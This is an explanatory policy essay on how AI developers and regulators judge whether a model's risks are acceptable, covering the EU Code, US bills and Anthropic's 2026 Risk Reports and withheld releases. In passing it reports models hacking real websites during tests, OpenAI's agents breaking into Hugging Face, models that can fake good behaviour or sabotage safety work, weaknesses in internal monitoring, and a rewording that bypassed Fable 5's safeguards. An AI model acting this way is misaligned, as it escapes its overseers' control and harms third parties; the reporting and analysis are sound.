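The Code's criteria for accepting a risk do not include benefits. Developers must justify why the risk is acceptable, but they do not have to report the model's benefits. A recital instead invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess.

Benefits can influence the choice of safeguards. The Code encourages developers to find targeted methods, such as blocking help with biological weapons "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Because developers write their own acceptance criteria, they could also consider benefits when deciding where a tier begins, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. However, the Code has no provision for excusing a model above its limit because of medical advances.

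#### Support and criticism

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expected the Code to make companies' practices safer by turning the Act's general duties into concrete standards. METR (2025) published a template framework based mainly on the Code, with a section on accepting risk, but cautioned that this was not necessarily its ideal policy. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

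The experts who led the drafting of that chapter thought it was the best framework of its kind, but they doubted that the EU was ready to enforce it. They had written it for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the Commission to review the Code regularly, for example every two years. Staffing matters a great deal because each developer sets its own tiers, margins and criteria, and the test is strict only if the AI Office can recognise a bad justification.

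### New York's ban on "unreasonable risk"

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed a more direct rule, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Under it, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. California's legislature had passed a similar ban in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

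The word "unreasonable" makes benefits part of the decision again because of how American law uses it. In negligence cases, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. If a $10 million safeguard would reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 3% to 1%, it would prevent $20 million of expected harm, so releasing the model without it would be unreasonable. Courts may also consider how useful an activity is when they judge the remaining risk, so a valuable model could have passed at a level of risk that would have been unacceptable for a trivial one.

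The word had drawbacks as a release rule. A developer would have had to predict how a court would later judge a risk that nobody could estimate well, and the state would have had to prove its case with the same weak evidence. Still, the law would have held every large developer to one standard, rather than to a limit each had chosen for itself.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments replaced the ban with duties similar to California's before any court had to interpret it. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

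### Disclosure in California and audits in Illinois

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* summarised the bill as requiring developers of highly capable models to publish safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report incidents within 15 days, share internal assessments with the state in confidence, and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine developers for breaking these rules, but the law sets no maximum risk, so a developer that has followed the required process can lawfully release a model after disclosing a high risk.

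Disclosure can still affect a decision, because investors, customers and journalists can compare a company's conduct with its published policy, and a company that expects this may be more careful. Anthropic supported the bill as a solid basis for national rules. It preferred a federal law to differing state laws but thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for one.

Illinois added audits in its own law, SB 315. With disclosure alone, outsiders have to trust what the company reports, and audits give them a check on it. But when an auditor checks a company against its own policy, the company still sets the standard. A developer with a strict policy could therefore fail with a safer model than one that passes under a lax policy.

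### Washington considers vetting models

The Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation, but in May 2026 the New York Times reported that officials were looking for a way to assess powerful models before approving their release. The report came after Anthropic postponed the general release of Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software.

A computer scientist writing in Westword doubted that officials would know what to test for. Researchers had shown that filters added to an existing model were unreliable, and some models could fake good behaviour. He thought neither software engineers nor members of Congress knew how to build dependable protections. He still favoured legal limits based on society's expectations, and suggested that developers reveal more about their training data and ethical principles.

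In an executive order signed in early June 2026, Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency would lead the work of developing classified tests to identify and assess these models. The order also created a clearinghouse for companies and operators of critical infrastructure to work together on cyber threats.

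Submission was voluntary, so the order gave officials an early look at a model but no veto. Classification may stop attackers from learning what the tests cover, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government's standard is strict or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

That same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from public use, then lifted the controls. Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis, and policy experts warned that improvised executive action could undermine American leadership in AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing.

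On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and unenforceable in court. The Associated Press reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These measures may show whether a company follows its procedures, but they set no level of risk at which it must hold back a model.

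The accord also drew attention to how companies justify competing. In a list of complaints reprinted by thezvi, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised Anthropic for commenting after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better but defended the underlying strategy, saying that Anthropic had more influence on the rest of the industry when its models were among the best.

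### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Congress had meanwhile begun to consider a binding law. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the harm had to come from a model helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack, or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

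The draft relied on the same tools as the state laws but added stronger penalties and an outside check. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they followed it. Before each release, they would disclose which risks they had assessed, what they found and what they did in response. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

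The bill would also have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), labour unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours. Its sponsors replied that states would keep control over how people use AI, but critics thought safety depended most on how companies build it.

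The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and put its safety rules into the FRONTIER Act. They introduced the act on 23 July, with provisions for audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists it as H.R. 9925.

The bill holds developers to one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed it because competing organisations, licensed by the government, could improve their testing methods without waiting for Congress to amend the law. The government could revoke a licence if an organisation's work proved unreliable. Fathom wanted one important change, which was to let officials make companies fix weaknesses early rather than act only once a catastrophe was imminent.

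"Adequate" is about as vague as "acceptable", but the verifiers would have to interpret and apply it as well as the developer, and officials could write more detailed rules. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which suggested that those rules might need to cover containing models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam then sought to add language on containment to the bill and wanted a committee to take it up in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By mid-September, Obernolte hoped instead for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

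### How much proof to block a model

In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model created a foreseeable and imminent danger of a disaster that would kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

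Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator if the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency or official could do so.

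| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is the government's role in choosing evaluators? | It licenses them and can revoke a licence | The Commerce Department registers them |
| Who can halt a model? | The government, using an emergency power | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Can officials write detailed rules? | Yes, with broad powers | Hardly at all |

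Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, made the comparison of rulemaking and emergency powers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that he called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He also said that a president could abuse a stronger emergency power to punish a company he disliked, which is a reason to prefer a weaker one. Anthropic had some experience of this problem, since the government had suspended its best models in June without going to court. Bullock thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act because auditors would be employed continuously and have better access to information.

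Others were much harsher. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad", as quoted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a collection of reactions by the blogger thezvi. Thezvi objected that the draft would override important state laws in return for some transparency and little enforcement. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so much of the dispute is about whether the draft would be a strong law. Calvin argued that it set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model. Amodei replied that he had publicly called for a government power to block releases when the idea was still unpopular.

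Calvin's criticism is strongest for rare catastrophes. Suppose one model is almost certain to enable a $1.1 billion cyberattack next week, while another has a 1% chance of contributing to a million deaths over the next year. The second model's expected toll is 10,000 deaths, but a judge could easily decide that only the first danger was imminent. The published accounts of the draft give no probability at which a risk becomes serious enough to act on.

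Harm spread across many incidents might also be excluded. Anterola and colleagues' figures implied that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion a year in cybercrime damage. California's law applies its $1 billion figure to a single incident. If a court read the similar wording in Anthropic's draft the same way, thousands of smaller attacks would not count, whatever their total damage.

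The government would also have difficulty with evidence. The trial of 153 biology novices would probably have missed even a true doubling of their success rate. A judge who waited for clear proof of imminent danger might get it only after somebody had built a weapon. The same standard would be easier to meet for cyberattacks, because testers can repeat a simulated intrusion many times. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading labs had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The draft does not require such harm to have happened already, but a court would have no past case to compare with.

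Neither bill, as its supporters and critics describe it, requires an assessment of a model's benefits. That is defensible for an emergency power, since few benefits would justify an imminent attack on that scale, but less satisfactory for an ordinary release decision. Suspending a model that hospitals use would harm patients, and the reported procedure does not explain how a judge should weigh that harm.

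A third proposal came from the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Disclosure and outside audits have the best chance of agreement and are much less divisive than the power to halt a model. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, found that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and audits.

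Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in the November elections. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on 1 December that it was unclear what Congress would do with that mandate. Some incoming committee leaders were already resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. States may act sooner because Democrats also won full control of six more state governments.

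## 2026: Anthropic's written risk-benefit determinations

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3, which requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include a risk-benefit determination explaining whether the benefits of the company's work justify the risks. Anthropic took on this duty voluntarily, since neither the American bills nor the European Code of Practice requires developers to show a model's benefits. In its first two reports, published in February and August, Anthropic concluded that the benefits justified the risks.

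### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed limit

Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk of its own models acceptable, whatever its rivals did. It now argues that keeping such a promise could make the world less safe, because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, meaning that no company can achieve the safer outcome alone. It acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

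Whether a pause increases total harm depends on who takes over the work. Suppose a careful developer serves 60% of users and causes 2 units of expected harm a year, while a careless rival serves the other 40% and causes 10. If the careful developer pauses and half its users switch to the rival, the rival serves 70% of the original users and, at the same rate of harm per user, causes 17.5 units, compared with a total of 12 before the pause. If only a tenth switch, the total falls to 11.5. The pause reduces expected harm only if fewer than about 13% of the careful developer's users switch.

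A leading company also pushes its rivals to move faster, so its pause might slow them down. If the pause cut the rival's harm per user by a fifth, a third of the careful developer's users would have to switch before the pause increased total harm. Whether Anthropic's argument is right depends on these numbers, and nobody has good estimates of them.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The company has stopped listing the exact controls that future models will need because it found such lists too rigid. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that a particular catastrophe will not become significantly more likely.

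| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to show | Does Anthropic expect to meet that standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| Well-funded teams make new weapons with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Protect against more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection | The same for well-funded attackers, probably with much stronger security | It does not say |
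| Misaligned models, which act on goals their developers did not intend, sabotage important work | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | Models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Yes, but without a guarantee |
| AI automates research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and audit its models | Neither states nor company insiders can use the models to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves | It expects to lead the industry, but guarantees nothing |

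Anthropic is most confident about the threats it already has safeguards for. It promises least about AI that automates research, which it thinks could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

Two firm promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to having one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor has a comparable model, the situation that led Anthropic to change its policy. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it would use its own judgement to decide.

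A model counts as highly capable once it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. That happens if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic clarified that an unchanged pace does not count as a doubling, however much of it is due to AI. For example, if progress would have slowed to a quarter of its old rate without AI, but AI kept it at the old rate, that part of the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wanted to detect a runaway acceleration.

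### How Anthropic reaches a determination

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Under this version, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those covered in earlier reports. The report describes the models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication.

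For each threat, Anthropic presents evidence of what its models can do and how well its safeguards work, then assesses the residual risk. It must assess the absolute risk, so it cannot dismiss a danger by citing a rival's model. It also discusses whether it has crossed any of the thresholds in its recommendations and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding standard. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

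The policy includes no scale for these ratings and no formula for combining them. Anthropic (2026) says on its page about the policy's history that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but the overall ratings are words such as "low".

Anthropic also doesn't have to make a determination each time it releases a model. When it releases one that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but it doesn't have to include the benefits. A model could therefore be in public use for months before a determination covers it, and the company may then assess it together with several others.

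Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then approve it and decide what to do about development and release. They send the result to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. In April, the Trust gained the power to request an external review.

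Some circumstances add further steps.

| Circumstance | What Anthropic must also do |
|---|---|
| Industry-wide risk is high, and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal risk | Compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how this affected the assessment, analyse the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation |
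| Marginal risk plays a major role in the decision | Get explicit approval from the board and the Trust |
| The report covers a highly capable model, and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk | Give the report to at least one independent reviewer, who is asked to comment publicly within 30 days |
| The Trust asks for an external review | Arrange one, in public or in private |

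Benefits deserve closer analysis when the danger is greater. Anthropic must also describe its lobbying, because the collective-action argument can become an excuse, and a company that blames its rivals for a race should be trying to end it. But the policy does not define "high" risk or a "major" role, so the executives whose decision would need extra approval also have a large say in whether the rule applies.

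### February: two sentences

Most of the roughly 100 pages in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) are about risk. The company based most of its analysis on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. It rated the risks from sabotage, automated research and known chemical or biological weapons as very low, and the risk from new weapons of that kind as low, with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic gave just under four pages to benefits. It named three kinds that it thought depended on its staying among the leading developers. It could put extra effort into especially valuable uses of AI, such as medicine and education. It could develop safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy and for governments to require. And it could inform the public and policymakers about AI more credibly than an outsider could.

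Anthropic gave numbers for a few of its examples. Non-profits got discounts of 70% to 75%, and in the previous 28 days more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors, which link Claude to scientific literature. These figures measure activity rather than how much faster the scientists worked or what they discovered. Anthropic did not estimate the value of any benefit in money or lives.

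The determination is two sentences long. Anthropic repeated that the risks were low, with one caveat about speeding up AI development elsewhere. It concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work kept the company in a position to do beneficial things.

A footnote in an appendix describes something closer to a calculation of expected harm. Anthropic says there that, when choosing which threats to study, it sometimes roughly estimates expected damages and at other times "simply" reasons informally about which threats are likely and large. It did not publish any such estimate in its determination.

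Anthropic counted only the good it does beyond what the rest of the industry would do anyway. This is the right approach for a marginal comparison, but it leaves out most of what ordinary customers gain from Claude. Because the benefits are tied to the company and not to a particular model, any model that keeps Anthropic among the leaders is credited with the same benefits, so the determination cannot help anyone choose between two releases.

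The main drawback of being a leading company was harder to assess. By building strong models, Anthropic may help other developers catch up, because it shows them what is possible, attracts investment to the industry, and produces outputs that they can train on without permission. Anthropic thought this might raise the risk by leaving less time for safety research and regulation, or lower it by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states, but it could not tell which effect was larger. It therefore counted the benefits of staying at the frontier in its determination without settling whether staying there did more harm than good.

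Anthropic made a more concrete trade-off in its section on new biological weapons. It could have extended its filters to every use of a model that might contribute to such a weapon, but that would have blocked much useful life sciences research. The company doubted that it could bring the risk down to "very low" in a way that justified the loss to society, so it left the filters as they were and accepted the remaining risk for the sake of that research. Anthropic later promised, in version 3.4 of its policy, stronger protection across more uses once a model crosses the threshold for new weapons.

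### August: higher risk, same conclusion

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is nearly twice as long and covers the company's models up to 15 July, including an unreleased one it calls Model 2. Anthropic set out its case on misalignment as a chain of claims, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic formalised this part of the report more than the others.

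The argument divides misalignment into kinds. For each one, the expected harm is:

probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Adding up the results gives the total risk. Some misalignment is already known. Of the unknown kinds, pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, so testers should notice it, but context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrow circumstances that tests could miss.

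| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to limit catastrophic harm |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely to limit catastrophic harm |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to limit catastrophic harm |

Two more claims support the rest: that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, and that Anthropic has considered enough ways things could go wrong. Anthropic analyzed only misalignment that arises naturally, because it judged the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment to be low.

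thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted the formula as correct bookkeeping but doubted that anyone could measure what goes into it. Words do not multiply the way numbers do. "Very unlikely" might mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 10,000 to another, and the answer changes a hundredfold. He also objected to the claim that safeguards would probably limit pervasive misalignment, since misalignment that has gone unnoticed throughout a model's behaviour has already defeated many of them.

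Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In one set of tests, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. thezvi thought this cast doubt on Anthropic's whole argument, because so much of it depends on the company noticing when a model misbehaves.

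Other ratings rose too.

| Threat | February rating | August rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Known weapons: very low but not negligible. New weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty | Low but not negligible |

Anthropic also decided that its February rating for biological risk had been too favourable, and raised it from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a related failure, in which contractors who gave feedback on the models, about 50,000 people in all, had used them over eleven months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's main worry was that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere.

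The February determination therefore relied on a safety rating that Anthropic no longer defends. The conclusion still held because the company had required only that each risk be "low", and each still was. In August, according to thezvi, Anthropic again concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test.

Anthropic listed more benefits this time, including delaying the release of Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could use it first, refusing certain military and surveillance uses, supporting state safety laws, and publishing information about its models' risks. In most of these cases, Anthropic thinks it behaves better than a less careful company would in its place. These count as benefits only if such a company would otherwise have taken that place, so they depend on the collective-action argument that Anthropic used in rewriting its policy.

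Anthropic did not name a rating at which the test would fail. Three ratings got worse between February and August without changing the result, and readers cannot tell whether a rating of "medium" would have. The European Code, by contrast, requires a developer to tell the AI Office what would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk.

### How much "low" could cost

Anthropic's published estimates for biological weapons show why the missing numbers matter. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimates that a given group or state has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to design an unprecedentedly dangerous weapon, that an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and that a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying these gives a probability between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group or state. The overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which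 is what ten such groups or states would produce.

Anthropic noted that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. It thought a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the high estimate of 1 in 50 per decade implies about $400 billion of expected damage a year, and the low estimate implies about $1 billion.

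The next step is to estimate what share of that danger comes from Anthropic's models. A 1% share implies expected damage of $10 million to $4 billion a year, and a 10% share implies $100 million to $40 billion. A reader could reasonably call any of these risks "low" because a catastrophe remains unlikely, but the benefits needed to justify them differ by up to a factor of 4,000. Thezvi thought even the high estimate was too low, and pointed out that past weapons programmes had caused accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

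Anthropic has some figures it could set against these. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude during an Ebola outbreak to write situation reports in under an hour, a job that had taken up to a day. Security teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them.

OMB's threshold analysis can work out how large an unpriced benefit would have to be to offset the expected damage. If that damage were $4 billion, finding each of those flaws would have to save an average of about $120,000. If it were $40 billion, the average would have to be about $1.2 million. Software engineers could discuss whether either figure was plausible, but they would also have to consider how many of the flaws another company's model would have found and how much the same ability helped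 attackers. The answer would be rough, but critics could dispute it more specifically than they can dispute the word "low".

### What outsiders found

The best-documented outside check is METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which traces how Anthropic came to rate the risk from automated research "very low" in February. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so neither it nor any weaker model could automate research of any kind. But Opus 4.6 already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer be used to measure how far it was from doing that job. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

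A survey of 16 people proves little even if they all agree. If all 16 had said that the model could not replace a junior researcher, up to about 17% of the wider staff might still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. A larger sample would fix that, but not the more serious problem that colleagues who use the same model for the same kind of work may all misjudge it in the same way. They also work for the company whose risk they are rating. Anthropic had admitted earlier in February that ruling out its previous threshold for automated research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

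By August Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that the company's researchers had already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%, a mark that two more gains of the same size would pass. CoBench improves on asking colleagues because outsiders can compare scores from one report to the next, though Anthropic wrote the test and chose the mark.

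A METR employee also tested the system Anthropic uses to monitor its models inside the company. The employee found several new weaknesses, all less severe than those Anthropic already knew about. This finding is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic was already running the system with the more severe weaknesses.

In October, thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarised METR's latest view as questioning the Risk Report's method while affirming that the risk was low. An outside expert can reach the same rating as the company for different reasons, which is somewhat reassuring about today's models. But a weak method matters more as the risk approaches the limit, when experts are less likely to agree on the rating without a sound method.

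Anthropic also included Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. One concern in the review was that developers who know which behaviour they will measure may improve the measured result instead of the behaviour. Thezvi had the same concern. A model's criticism can be useful, but Claude is the product under review, and Anthropic both trained it and decides whether to act on its findings.

These checks concern risk. Under the policy, external reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and how to reduce the risks further. The reviewers may disagree with any important claim, possibly including the determination, but they are not required to assess the benefits. When the August report came out, the Trust had not requested an external review of it.

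### Can a company fail its own test?

Thezvi thought Anthropic could not be objective about whether its own work was worth the risk, and the company's financial incentives support his view. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A finding that its AI development did more harm than good would destroy much of that value. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, released a statement criticising the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

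Others object to the change of policy itself. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the loss of the promise to slow down or stop among his complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, calls the new version a plan of action and not a set of commitments. It argues that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and that the new policy asks them to trust a company that could change the policy at any time. The forecaster Peter Wildeford thought Anthropic's experiment in self-governance would largely have failed if the company did not, while it was in the lead, at least match the rules it recommended for everyone.

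Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or influence, including strict filters on biology, the delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety. But in each case it restricted a product or a customer without concluding that its work as a whole was unjustified, so they do not show that its determinations can come out against it. Anthropic has passed its test twice without stating what would count as failing, which gives an outsider little reason to change their mind about the company.

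The collective-action argument is a serious answer to critics who want Anthropic to stop regardless of what others do. In the earlier example, a pause by the careful developer could raise the total harm by almost half. But the example also shows that the argument works only for a developer that is safer than whoever would replace it. Every company can claim to be that developer, but the claim is always false for the least careful one.

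So the argument needs a comparison with competitors, but Anthropic's policy requires one only when industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk is part of the case. In February and August, the company rated the risks as low but still counted its good conduct relative to other developers as a benefit. Publishing the comparison in every report would let outsiders check whether Anthropic's safeguards are better, and by how much.

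In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties, rather than the developers themselves, to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until then, Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures. The review will not assess whether the company's conclusions were right.

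## 2026: models withheld, restricted or released in stages

Anthropic's determinations cover the company's work as a whole, but between April and November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI decided on releases one model at a time. Most of these decisions depended on the models' hacking ability, which helps people who repair software as well as those who attack it.

### Mythos Preview: a head start for defenders

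In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought posed extraordinary risks to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers. Anthropic gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale.

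The argument for giving defenders a flaw-finding model first is that they can fix many of the flaws before anyone attacks. If attackers get the model on the same day, they can exploit any flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model can find 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fix half of the remaining ones every four weeks. A 12-week head start would leave 125 unfixed. Defenders fix the most flaws in the early weeks, so each extra week of delay prevents less damage than the one before. If each unfixed flaw would cause $1 million of damage on general release, and each week of delay costs ordinary users $30 million in lost benefits, the best delay is about ten weeks. After that, another week costs more than the damage it prevents. Anthropic announced no date for a wider release, so outsiders have none to compare with such an estimate.

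A head start helps less if attackers soon get an equally good model from someone else, or if the owners of vulnerable systems don't install the fixes. It also protects people unevenly. A bank that writes its own software gains little if it isn't among the chosen organisations, though it still benefits from repairs to widely used browsers and operating systems.

Anthropic's written rules did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examined whether the model might act on its own in ways that later lead to serious harm, for example by tampering with safety research. It estimated how likely the model was to attempt this and how likely an attempt was to succeed, and rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic thought the model was its best aligned so far, although the model sometimes used worrying methods to get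 around obstacles. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security, which it considered tolerable for this model but not for a much more capable one.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, its strongest model, for a reason outside its own thresholds. Its scaling policy sets out plans for four dangers, none of which is ordinary hacking by customers, and the model's rating of "very low" would not have stopped a general release. That rating applied only to the restricted release. Because so few outsiders could use the model, Anthropic left out the ways it might cause harm in their hands.

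Anthropic's board could have overruled the decision, but no US law required a regulator to approve it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model in two forms

Project Glasswing kept nearly everyone from using a very capable model, even for harmless purposes. In June Anthropic addressed this by releasing one model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, with safeguards that were meant to block its hacking skills and leave its other abilities intact, while trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions.

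Amazon then found that a simple rewording could get Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked, Techzine reports. The US government responded by restricting exports of both forms, and Fable 5 was unavailable for about three weeks.

Whether the government overreacted depends on which risk it should have considered. Anthropic tested a handful of other models and found that weaker ones could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. The bypass therefore added little marginal risk, and Techzine agreed with Anthropic that it was minor. But an official could reasonably worry about absolute risk, because a safeguard that fails against a simple rewording might also fail when someone wants help with an attack that only the strongest models can carry out. Techzine also quoted a claim that the US National Security Agency had used Mythos to break into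 classified systems in hours instead of weeks.

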